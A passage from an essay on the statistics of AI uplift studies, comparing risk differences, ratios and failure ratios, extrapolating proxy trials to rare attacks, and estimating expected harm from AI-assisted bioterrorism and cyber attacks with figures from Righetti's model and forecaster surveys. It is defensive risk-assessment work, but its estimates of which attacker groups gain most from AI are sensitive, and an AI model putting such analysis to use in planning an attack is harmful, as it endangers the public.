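Scores are most useful when everyone fails, because they can show a developer that critical failures are becoming fewer before anyone gets to zero. A developer that counted only workable plans would have recorded zero for each Anthropic model in the table, and could not have told whether the models were getting closer to helping someone succeed. In the virology trials, the average number of critical failures was 9.57 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 8.36 with Opus 4, between 5.6 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Progress was not steady, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and the time limits varied.

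Trials that measure scores also need fewer participants than trials that count successes. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 13 points, a trial with ten people in each arm has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points. If the same trial counted successes and nobody in the control arm succeeded, at least five of the ten people with AI would have to succeed for a two-sided Fisher's test to give a P value below 0.05. Hong and colleagues tracked step-by-step progress in their laboratory trial because so few people finished.

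These reasons justify scoring plans, but not dividing the average scores. The difference between the averages reflects the same progress, and researchers can use it directly in a statistical test. To draw conclusions about success from either the ratio or the difference, they would have to find out how often plans with different scores work, for example by having people carry out protocols for harmless tasks.

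There is little evidence of that kind so far. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) cites the higher scores in the company's planning trial as a sign that AI could plausibly help a malicious non-expert. It also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, and even the people without AI did surprisingly well. The pilot used an older model and much easier tasks than the planning trial, so the two results don't conflict, but neither shows how many more people would succeed in the laboratory if their plans scored 63% instead of 25%.

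## Whether a trial's effect holds at a much lower baseline

Uplift researchers usually test AI on a task much easier than a real attack, so they need a way to extrapolate the result to a harder one. Suppose 30% of people in a proxy trial succeed without AI and 60% succeed with it. If only 0.1% would succeed at the real task without AI, how many would succeed with it?

The answer depends on which measure of AI's effect stays the same. Besides the risk difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio, there is a fourth candidate, the failure ratio, which is the share of would-be failures that still fail with AI:

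failure ratio = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

In the proxy trial, the failure rate fell from 70% to 40%, so the failure ratio is 40/70, or 0.57. Medical papers often call this ratio the survival ratio, because the outcome they count is usually death, and the people without that outcome are the survivors.

| What stays the same | Value in the proxy trial | Formula for success with AI | Prediction for the real task |
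|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 30 points | p0 + 0.3 | 30.1% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 2 × p0 | 0.2% |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 3.5 × p0 / (1 − p0 + 3.5 × p0) | 0.35% |
| Failure ratio | 0.57 | 1 − 0.57 × (1 − p0) | 42.9% |

The highest prediction is more than 200 times the lowest, and a bigger proxy trial would do little to narrow this range. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 1.4 to 2.8, which gives predictions from 0.14% to 0.28%. The interval for the risk difference is about 17 to 43 points, which gives predictions from 17% to 43%. Within each interval, the highest prediction is at most about 2.5 times the lowest, but the lowest prediction from the risk difference is about 60 times the highest from the risk ratio.

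All four measures fit the proxy trial perfectly because it has only one baseline. Choosing one to carry over to the real task therefore requires assumptions about why people fail at that task and how AI helps. If AI doubled the success rate in the trial, the prediction that it would also double the rate on the real task is a hypothesis that whatever makes the real task harder doesn't change that ratio.

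Doctors face the same problem when they treat a patient who is healthier or sicker than the people in a trial. According to Huitfeldt's *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), both the Cochrane handbook and the GRADE guidelines, which many medical organisations use to rate evidence, recommend combining the patient's baseline with the trial's risk ratio. For the uplift example, this method gives 0.2%, the lowest of the four predictions.

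### No effect is constant on every scale

If AI has any effect and baselines differ, the effect must vary on the absolute scale, the relative scale or both, because adding the same number of percentage points to two different baselines multiplies them by different amounts. VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, similarly notes that effect modification, where an effect differs between groups, can be present on one scale and absent on another.

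Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give an example from trials of drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, some patients had a 1.5% risk of a stroke within five years, and others had a 20% risk. The drugs cut the risk by 40% in both groups, but the absolute reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 points in the second. Doctors would therefore have to treat 167 lower-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 13 higher-risk patients.

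A claim such as "AI helps novices more than experts" is therefore incomplete without a scale, because novices could have the larger relative gain while experts have the larger absolute gain, as in the invented trials A and B.

### Counting successes or failures

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a way to choose between the ratios in a 1958 paper called *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* Huitfeldt explains that Sheps wanted researchers to divide by the number of people whom the treatment could have affected. A vaccine can prevent polio only in people who would otherwise catch it, so the natural measure is the share of those people whom it protects. For smoking, which can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, it is the share of those people who die.

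Like smoking, AI help makes the outcome that researchers count more likely. It can create a success only where there would have been a failure, so Sheps's rule divides by the failures and gives the failure ratio.

W. S. Abbott, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, had already published an equivalent formula for insect sprays in 1925. If 20% of insects die without the spray and 60% die with it, the spray has killed half of the 80% that would have lived.

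Colnet and colleagues illustrate the logic with an imaginary trial from Huitfeldt's earlier work. Its researchers force a random half of the participants to play Russian roulette once, then count deaths from any cause over 28 days. The game kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived. If nobody would otherwise have died, the death rate rises by 16.7 percentage points. If 60% would have died anyway, it rises by only 6.7 points. The failure ratio, which here compares survival rates, is 5/6 in both cases because the game kills the same fraction of would-be survivors.

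This argument assumes that the treatment never works in the opposite direction. This may well be false for AI, since a model can give bad advice to somebody who would have managed without it, as the incorrect DNA sequences in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest. The argument also assumes that a single kind of mechanism accounts for the whole effect. The most important assumption at low baselines is that the share of people whom the treatment can affect does not depend on the baseline.

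*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), by Huitfeldt and four colleagues, takes its title from Sheps's paper. It uses causal models to show that the ratio Sheps preferred will be stable between groups of patients under certain biological conditions. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title, a reader objects to the independence premise because whatever puts a patient at extra risk of a side effect may also make the drug more likely to cause it.

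The independence premise is likely to fail for uplift in a way that makes 42.9% too high. Someone who fails an easy task may lack only one thing, which AI can supply, but someone who fails to build a weapon probably lacks several, and AI has to supply all of them. The share of failures that AI can turn into successes would then shrink as the task gets harder.

Huitfeldt's own account also describes a mechanism that favours the risk ratio. He imagines hidden "switches" that determine how a person responds to a drug. With one kind of switch, the drug is enough to cause the outcome. For example, carriers of a genetic variant might have an allergic reaction whenever they take it. If this switch explains the whole effect and is unrelated to the baseline, the failure ratio is stable. With another kind, the drug is necessary for the outcome, so carriers cannot have a reaction without it, even if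 they are exposed to something else that might trigger one. The risk ratio is then stable.

Huitfeldt thinks the second kind is rare in biology and offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors had no modern drugs, so a variant that makes a drug sufficient for some outcome would have had no effect, and natural selection could have left it in place. A variant that makes the drug necessary would have affected everyone who carried it, so selection could have acted on it. Natural selection has not shaped the steps of a cyber attack in this way, and a person who needs AI for only one step would not be unusual. Sheps's rule may be a good default for drugs, but this evolutionary argument for it does not apply to AI uplift.

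### What collections of medical trials show

Medicine has many sets of trials that test similar treatments at different baselines, so researchers can look for the measure of effect that varies least across them. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) explains that a measure that varies less is better for applying the effect to another population.

*Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) found that across 551 systematic reviews, the risk ratio and odds ratio were about equally consistent, and both were more consistent on average than the risk difference. Deeks also examined 114 meta-analyses. Treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the greatest absolute benefit in trials where that outcome was most common without treatment, as would be expected if the treatment reduced the risk of that outcome by the same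 proportion in every trial.

Preventive treatments make a bad outcome less common, while AI makes success more common, so a constant risk ratio for those treatments doesn't necessarily mean that uplift researchers should carry over the risk ratio. If failure is the counterpart of the stroke or the infection, because it is the outcome AI prevents, then a constant ratio of bad outcomes means a constant failure ratio, and the predicted success rate for the real task is 42.9% instead of 0.2%. One could also reasonably match the outcomes by rarity, with success in place of the stroke, and get the opposite answer. Deeks found that the ratio of good outcomes and the ratio of bad outcomes gave the most dissimilar predictions of the four measures he compared, so the choice makes a big difference.

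Other epidemiologists doubt that the risk difference varies more across trials than ratios do. In *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele point out that the claim comes from statistical tests of whether trials share the same effect. These tests reject a constant risk difference more often than a constant ratio, but that may be because they have more power to detect variation in the risk difference.

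The invented trials A and B show how this happens. Their risk differences were 4 and 40 percentage points and their risk ratios were 5 and 2, so the effect varied on both scales. A standard test strongly rejects equality of the two differences. For the ratios, it gives a P value of about 0.24, because trial A's ratio depends on only two successes in the control arm. Someone who counted rejections would conclude that the ratio was more stable, but trial A was too small for the test to detect that the ratio varied.

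The three epidemiologists published a fuller critique in 2015. UNC's *Lesson9 Non uniform treatment effects* (2019), a set of teaching slides, summarises it and includes the further objection that it is unclear how to compare the amount of variation across scales. One scale is in percentage points and the others are in multiples. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (2022), Zhao, Slate and colleagues try to compare the amounts directly instead of counting test results.

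Panagiotou and Trikalinos, in a commentary on the critique, ask whether effects in nature tend to be multiplicative, additive "or something else". There may be no general answer. Deeks recommended combining the empirical evidence with an informed debate about the pattern to expect from the particular treatment. Even if one pattern clearly prevailed in medicine, applying it to the uplift example would require a large extrapolation. The baselines in the stroke trials differ by a factor of 13, while those of the proxy task and the real task differ by a factor of 300.

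### The case for the odds ratio

Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agreed with the 2015 critique about the power of the tests, but complained that it left out the theoretical reasons for expecting the odds ratio to vary less. In papers from 2020 and 2022, Doi and colleagues called on medical researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, which they considered more portable between baselines. Xiao and colleagues replied that odds ratios are not portable either.

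One such reason is that an odds ratio can take any value at any baseline, whereas a risk ratio of 2 is impossible when 60% already succeed. Wang (2022) answers in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* that arguments of this kind show only that a measure's possible values do not depend on the baseline, not that its actual value stays the same. The odds ratio could be 3.5 on both the proxy task and the real one, but it could also be 3.5 on one and 300 on the other. The odds ratio is also non-collapsible, so even if AI multiplied every individual's odds by the same number, two populations with different mixes of skill could have different overall odds ratios.

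One plausible mechanism would keep the odds ratio constant. In this model, people succeed when their skill plus their luck exceeds the task's difficulty, and AI adds the same amount of skill for everyone. If luck follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same number. The gain in percentage points is largest for people near the borderline. With an odds ratio of 3.5, it peaks at about 30 percentage points when the baseline is 35%, and falls to a quarter of a point when the baseline is 0.1%.

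Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009, a different Wang), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derive a similar pattern from standard mathematical models of response, in which patients at moderate risk gain more than patients at low or high risk. They also note that the usual assumptions of a constant risk ratio or a constant odds ratio are empirical, with no theoretical basis.

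At very low baselines, this kind of model's prediction depends on the assumed distribution of luck, which the proxy trial cannot test. If luck follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the same rise from 30% to 60% implies that 1.0% would succeed on the real task, not 0.35%. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle, where the proxy trial took place, but differ at the extremes.

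### Re-weighting the people in the trial

Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference, although they show that for each measure there is some model of the world in which it captures a treatment's effect within every subgroup. They favour it because, among the measures that average sensibly over subgroups, only the risk difference can separate the effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. When the effect is separate from the baseline, researchers applying a result to another population have to adjust only for the characteristics that change the effect. With other measures, they generally have to adjust for every characteristic that influences the outcome and differs between the two populations.

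The theorem shows what the risk difference can do if the gain in percentage points does not depend on the baseline, but it gives no reason to think this holds in a given case. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge that in the Russian roulette example the gain does depend on the baseline, and the risk difference loses its advantage. They also note that success rates have limits. A gain of 30 points is impossible when more than 70% already succeed, while at a baseline of 0.1% it is possible but not necessarily likely.

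Their method of re-weighting subgroups is more useful for uplift. Take the earlier example with equal numbers of beginners, whose success rate rises from 2% to 15.5% with AI, and trained people, whose rate rises from 50% to 90%. Overall, the rate rises from 26% to 52.8%. If nine out of ten real attackers were beginners, weighting the two groups accordingly would give success rates of 6.8% without AI and 23% with it. Someone who knew only the trial's overall results, and carried one measure over to the 6.8% baseline, would have got a different answer each time:

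| Method | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|
| Re-weight the two groups | 23.0% |
| Keep the overall risk difference | 33.6% |
| Keep the overall risk ratio | 13.8% |
| Keep the overall odds ratio | 18.8% |
| Keep the overall failure ratio | 40.5% |

Re-weighting works only if the trial included every kind of person in the target population, a condition Colnet and colleagues call overlap. It also assumes that the target population attempts the same task as the trial participants. It can therefore correct for a different mix of attackers, but not for a harder task. If the real baseline is 0.1% because the attack has steps that nobody in the trial attempted, the trial has no subgroup to weight more heavily, and researchers need a model of the task itself.

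### When every step has to work

Suppose an attack has three steps, and people without AI have a 20% chance of getting through the first, 10% the second and 5% the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance at each step, the result is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.8%. The success rate is eight times as high, but the gain is only 0.7 percentage points.

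The risk ratios of the steps multiply along the chain. This makes the constant risk ratio exactly right in one situation, where the proxy trial tested a single step of the attack and AI makes no difference to the others. Doubling the chance at one step then doubles the chance of completing the whole attack. If AI also helps with the other steps, the overall ratio will be larger than the proxy trial's, and it can be far larger when there are many steps:

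| Steps without AI | Steps with AI | All steps without AI | All steps with AI | Risk ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 5% | 40%, 10%, 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 20%, 10%, 5% | 40%, 20%, 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 | 0.7 |
| 20%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 100%, 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 4.9 |
| Ten steps at 50% | Ten steps at 75% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 58 | 5.5 |
| Ten steps at 50% | Ten steps at 90% | 0.1% | 35% | 357 | 35 |

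The baseline is about the same in every row, so knowing it is not enough to predict the effect of AI. AI can make success fairly common by helping a little with each of ten moderately difficult steps, but with three very difficult steps it has to help enormously with all of them.

No step's probability can exceed 100%, which limits how much AI can multiply the success rate. In the third row of the table, AI makes two of the steps certain but does not help with the remaining step, so the success rate cannot exceed 5%.

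Each probability must also be conditional on completing the earlier steps, because the people who complete them tend to be more skilled than average. If half of a group are skilled, with an 80% chance at each of two steps, and half are unskilled, with a 10% chance at each, the average chance at the first step is 45%. Using that average for both steps and multiplying gives about 20%. In fact, 32.5% of the group would be expected to complete both, because most people who reach the second step are skilled, which raises the average chance there to 72%.

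AI can change who reaches the later steps. If it gave the unskilled people an 80% chance at the first step but no help with the second, the pass rate at the first step would rise from 45% to 80%. But the rate at the second would fall from 72% to 45%, because half of those attempting it would now be unskilled. Overall success would rise only from 32.5% to 36%. A proxy trial of the first step alone would give a risk ratio of 1.8, while the ratio for the whole task would be 1.1. This could partly explain why novices in the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues seemed to gain most on the early questions without finishing the harder chains much more often.

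Real attackers can often retry a step after failing, which favours using the failure ratio, the chance of failing with AI divided by the chance without it. If each try has a 20% chance of working, three independent tries have a 49% chance of at least one success. If AI doubles the chance per try to 40%, this rises to 78%, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2. The failure ratio, however, multiplies across tries. AI cuts the chance of failing each try from 80% to 60%, a ratio of 0.75, so the ratio for failing all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.42. The same holds for alternative routes to the same goal, if any one of them is enough.

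### When AI supplies the one thing missing

A task can have a baseline of 0.1% simply because it requires one obscure technique that only one person in a thousand knows, even if almost anyone who learned the technique could do the task. If AI successfully taught it to 43% of the others, about 43% of people would succeed, for a risk ratio of about 430. On a proxy task with a 30% baseline, the same AI might only double the success rate to 60%. AI would turn about 43% of failures into successes on both tasks, so the failure ratio is the steadier measure here.

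This mechanism is more likely when AI can do the hard part by itself. Claude Code, for instance, solved hacking challenges that people in the earlier cyber trial had almost never completed, so the low human baseline was a poor guide to how often somebody using Claude Code could succeed. In laboratory work, a person still has to carry out the procedure, and AI is less likely to remove every obstacle at once.

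AI can barely raise the absolute success rate if almost nobody can complete some other step. Suppose an attack requires a material that only one person in 100,000 can obtain, and AI does not make it easier to get. Then at most 0.001% of attempts can succeed, whether AI improves many other steps or supplies one missing fact. A proxy trial that gave the material to every participant would show an absolute gain that real attempts could not match. The risk ratio for the whole attack could still be large.

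### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same AI to similar people on versions of a task with different baselines. Given the proxy trial's rise from 30% to 60%, a harder version with a baseline of 1% would separate most of the predictions. Out of 100 people with AI, researchers would expect about 31 successes if the risk difference stayed constant, 2 if the risk ratio did, 3 if the odds ratio did, and 43 if the failure ratio did. A trial of ordinary size could distinguish the two low predictions from the two high ones. Distinguishing the risk ratio from the odds ratio would take roughly a thousand people in the AI arm, even if researchers knew both baselines exactly, but predictions this close would seldom need distinguishing.

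Researchers could lower the baseline by adding steps to the task or by making one step depend on more obscure knowledge, and AI might help a great deal in one case and hardly at all in the other. The harder versions of the task should therefore be hard for the same reasons as the real task.

Existing data allow a crude test of this kind. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised the average score from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the pathogen test. Treating these as success rates, and using the virology result to predict the pathogen score with AI, gives:

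| Measure carried over from the virology test | Predicted score on the pathogen test | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 33.0% | −8.3 |
| Risk ratio | 56.5% | +15.2 |
| Odds ratio | 45.3% | +4.0 |
| Failure ratio | 31.7% | −9.6 |

The odds ratio comes closest, but this is weak support for it because only ten people took part, the two tests cover different subjects, and one baseline is only twice the other. The predictions already range from 32% to 57%, which suggests they would be unreliable for a baseline hundreds of times lower.

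Data on individual steps would show whether AI improves success at all of them or leaves one that people still can't complete. Comparing pass rates only among people who reach a later step can mislead. If AI affects who gets there, the groups with and without AI may differ in other ways, despite the original random assignment. Researchers can avoid this by starting some participants at the later step, with a working product from the earlier one, and randomly assigning them to work with or without AI. They would also need some people to attempt the whole sequence, to measure how strongly success at one step correlates with success at another.

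An easier test is to compare skill groups within a single trial, since their baselines can differ. In the cyber trial, AI raised completion of the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. If the technical participants had the higher baseline, as seems likely, a constant risk ratio would have given them the larger gain. A constant failure ratio would fit the results only if at least 72% of the technical participants completed the chain without AI. RAND's summary omits the baselines, so the results cannot show whether either ratio was constant.

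Comparing people of different skill is also an imperfect substitute for comparing tasks of different difficulty. An AI that brings beginners up to the level of a trained professional could produce a large gain among beginners on the proxy task but help little on a task that most trained professionals fail.

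## What each measure says about expected harm

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success causes. Estimating how much harm AI would do therefore requires all three, not just the success rates of real attacks with and without AI. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths, although the true number will be either zero or a million.

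### Two formulas with the same answer

Suppose people make N attempts a year and each success causes harm L, with or without AI. Expected harm is then N × L × p0 without AI and N × L × p1 with it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the harm that AI adds:

added harm = N × L × (p1 − p0)

The term in brackets is the risk difference. Since p1 is the risk ratio times p0, the same quantity can also be written with the ratio:

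added harm = N × L × p0 × (risk ratio − 1) = existing expected harm × (risk ratio − 1)

The two formulas agree if they use the same numbers, but they require different information. Someone with a risk difference has to find out or guess how many attempts there are and how much harm a success would cause. Someone with a risk ratio needs the existing level of harm, which police or insurers may have on record even if nobody has counted the attempts.

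Without a baseline, a risk ratio doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. A ratio of 5 adds four times the existing harm, which could be four deaths a century or 40,000 a year. A risk difference of 4 percentage points is slightly more informative, because it means 4 extra successes in every 100 attempts. But 100 attempts could take a week or a thousand years, and a success could be a stolen password or an epidemic. Readers have to convert an odds ratio to a risk ratio or risk difference before they can use it to estimate harm.

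### Three attacks with ten attempts a year

Here are three invented attacks, each of which people attempt ten times a year:

| | Hard and catastrophic | Easy and small | Nearly impossible and catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 0.01% | 20% | 1 in a billion |
| Success with AI | 0.1% | 40% | 1 in 100 million |
| Risk difference | 0.09 points | 20 points | 0.0000009 points |
| Risk ratio | 10 | 2 | 10 |
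| Deaths per success | 1 million | 10 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths a year added by AI | 9,000 | 20 | 0.09 |

For the first attack, the added harm is 10 × 1,000,000 × 0.0009, or 9,000 deaths. The ratio formula gives the same figure, 1,000 × (10 − 1).

Neither measure ranks the three attacks correctly by how many expected deaths AI adds. The two catastrophic attacks have the same risk ratio, but AI adds 100,000 times as many expected deaths to the first as to the other. The easy attack has the largest risk difference, more than 200 times that of the hard one, yet AI adds only 20 expected deaths to it. Risk differences rank attacks correctly when the attacks have the same number of attempts and the same harm per success, and risk ratios do so when the attacks have the same expected harm without AI.

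A gain of 0.09 percentage points is far too small for an ordinary trial to detect. By the usual formula, detecting it would take about 10,600 people in each arm. The trial by Hong and colleagues was good evidence against gains of more than about 7 points on its core tasks. If those tasks had been the hard attack itself, a gain of 7 points would have meant 700,000 expected deaths a year. Whether an upper limit of 7 points is reassuring therefore depends on how much harm a success would cause.

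Expected harm also doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are. Even with AI, the hard attack has about a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, so in about 99 years out of 100 it kills nobody. A government might reasonably worry more about a 1% chance of a million deaths than about 10,000 certain deaths, although the expected harm is the same.

### When AI changes more than the success rate

So far, AI has affected only the probability of success. It could also persuade more people to try, let each of them try more often, or make a success more damaging. Writing N0 and L0 for the values without AI and N1 and L1 for the values with it, the formula becomes:

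added harm = N1 × L1 × p1 − N0 × L0 × p0

AI multiplies expected harm by the ratio of attempts, times the risk ratio, times the ratio of damage per success. An uplift trial measures only the risk ratio, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task. If AI doubled all three, expected harm would rise eightfold, but the trial would show a doubling. The trial would show no uplift if AI only doubled the number of attempts, even though expected harm would double.

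The number of attempts probably depends on the chance of success. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. AI could also lower expected harm, for example if false confidence in an ambitious plan led people to abandon a simpler one that would have worked.

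Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, built a model of what a trial result would imply for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people releases a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

- how many people have the education and money to try
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
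- what share of those could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- what share would want to
- how likely a release is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps people plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates had the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected annual deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000.

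In this scenario, Righetti assumes that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI could help them. Multiplying the model's central estimates gives an annual risk of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to the published results. If AI raised success rates but not the number of attempts, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from extra attempts, which no uplift trial would detect.

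In a second scenario, AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti estimates that the annual risk would then rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 because each epidemic would kill more people.

### Many novices or a few experts

Different groups of attackers gain different amounts from AI, so the total added harm is the sum of the harm added by each group. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year and AI raises their success rate by 1 percentage point, while experts make 10 attempts and gain 50 points. AI then gives the novices 10 extra successes a year and the experts 5. The novices add more expected harm unless an expert's success does at least twice as much damage as a novice's.

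Righetti's estimates allow a more realistic comparison between people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering:

| | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million |
| Attempts a year | 0.045 | 0.6 |
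| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 11 |
| Extra laboratory successes a year | 0.009 | 0.06 |

The graduates gain half as many percentage points as the biologists, but they account for nearly seven times as many extra successes, even if no more of them try than before. There are more than 100 times as many of them, which outweighs their being a tenth as likely to try. The gap narrows to less than three times after allowing for the obstacles outside the laboratory, which Righetti expects 65% to 67% of the biologists to overcome, but only 26% of the graduates. (The report's summary gives 33% for the graduates.)

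In this model, AI also changes where most of the risk comes from. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of it without AI and about a fifth with AI.

This comparison depends heavily on how likely each group is to try, which is among the model's least certain inputs. Righetti's 90% range for that likelihood among the graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million. At the bottom of that range, the graduates would account for fewer extra successes than the biologists.

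If the number of attempts stays the same, AI multiplies total harm by the average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of existing harm. A ratio of 11 among people who now cause almost no harm may therefore add less harm than a ratio of 2 among those who cause most of it.

### How mistakes about the baseline carry through

Nobody knows the baseline for a rare attack precisely. How this uncertainty affects an estimate of expected harm depends on the formula and where its numbers come from.

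In the hard attack from the first table, 0.1% of attempts succeed with AI and 0.01% succeed without it. If researchers knew the first figure but believed the second was 0.001%, they would calculate a risk difference of 0.099 percentage points instead of 0.09, and 9,900 added deaths instead of 9,000. The tenfold error in the baseline would change their estimate of added deaths by only 10%. However, they would calculate a risk ratio of 100 instead of 10. If they then multiplied the existing harm of 1,000 deaths by 99 (the risk ratio minus one), they would get 99,000 added deaths, which is 11 times too high.

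That mistake arises because the ratio uses the wrong baseline, while the 1,000 deaths reflect the true one. If the researchers had calculated the existing harm from their own baseline, they would have got 100 deaths, and both formulas would have given 9,900.

Overestimating the baseline is worse for the difference. If researchers believed that 0.1% succeed without AI, they would conclude that AI adds nothing. The difference also loses its advantage if researchers estimate success with AI by multiplying the baseline by a ratio from a trial on an easier task, because any error in the baseline then also causes an error in the difference.

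Another weakness of the difference formula is that it requires knowing the number of attempts, and failed or abandoned plots often leave no public record. Righetti notes that the United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts felt strongly that the true number of people with such intentions was above 10 a year. If they are right, an estimate of added harm based on the public count would be at least 30 times too low.

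The ratio formula avoids counting attempts, but it works only if there is a record of harm to multiply, as there usually is for common crimes. Righetti points out that no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, and such a record provides little information about the current risk. Fifty years without an event would be compatible, by the rule of three, with any annual risk up to about 6%.

One advantage of ratios is that some errors in the inputs cancel out. If Righetti has overestimated how many people would want to start an epidemic, the expected deaths with and without AI are both too high by the same factor, but the ratio between them is still right. The sevenfold rise in deaths is therefore more certain than either estimate of annual deaths. The 90% ranges for those estimates are 146 to 35,000 without AI and about 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

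The figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of Righetti's simulations, but expected harm is the mean. With ranges this wide, unlikely disasters can raise the mean far above the median. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for estimates that could be off by a large factor, the same range implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths.

### What forecasters expect from biological attacks

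Researchers can ask experts directly for the probability of a disaster instead of estimating each factor separately. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

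The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is five times the original risk, or 1.2 percentage points more. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum that would count, the increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, it would add 30,000.

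Unlike a trial result, these percentages reflect both how many people try and how often they succeed, so the fivefold rise is not a risk ratio for individual attempts. Part of the rise may also have causes other than AI. The experts may have assumed that a world in which AI matches top virologists would differ from today's in other ways, such as having better vaccines or cheaper laboratory equipment.

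Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model already did so when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate probably already applied.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models private and hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

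Individual forecasts vary widely around the median. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey that accompanied the trial by Hong and colleagues. The survey asked a separate panel of 77 people about outbreaks, including accidental ones, that kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If both groups accepted that AI would multiply the risk by five, the first would expect AI to add at most 0.02 percentage points and the second at least 4.

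Forecasters in this survey also raised their median forecast of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their forecast slightly more than doubled, although the success rate in the imagined trial was five times as high with AI. Multiplying the original forecast by five would have given 1.5%.

The smaller increase makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. If AI multiplied one third of the risk by five and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a trial in which 50% succeeded, ten times as many as in the 5% scenario. The median forecast was 1.3%, close to the total of 1.2% that results from multiplying the same third by ten. Forecasters may also have doubted that people who pass the trial's tasks could carry out an attack.

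Learning the real results had a modest effect on forecasts of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### A model of cyber losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected annual losses in dollars for nine kinds of cyber attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It estimates each factor for attackers with little or no AI, with the best AI of the time, and with AI that could do all the tasks in two tests of hacking ability.

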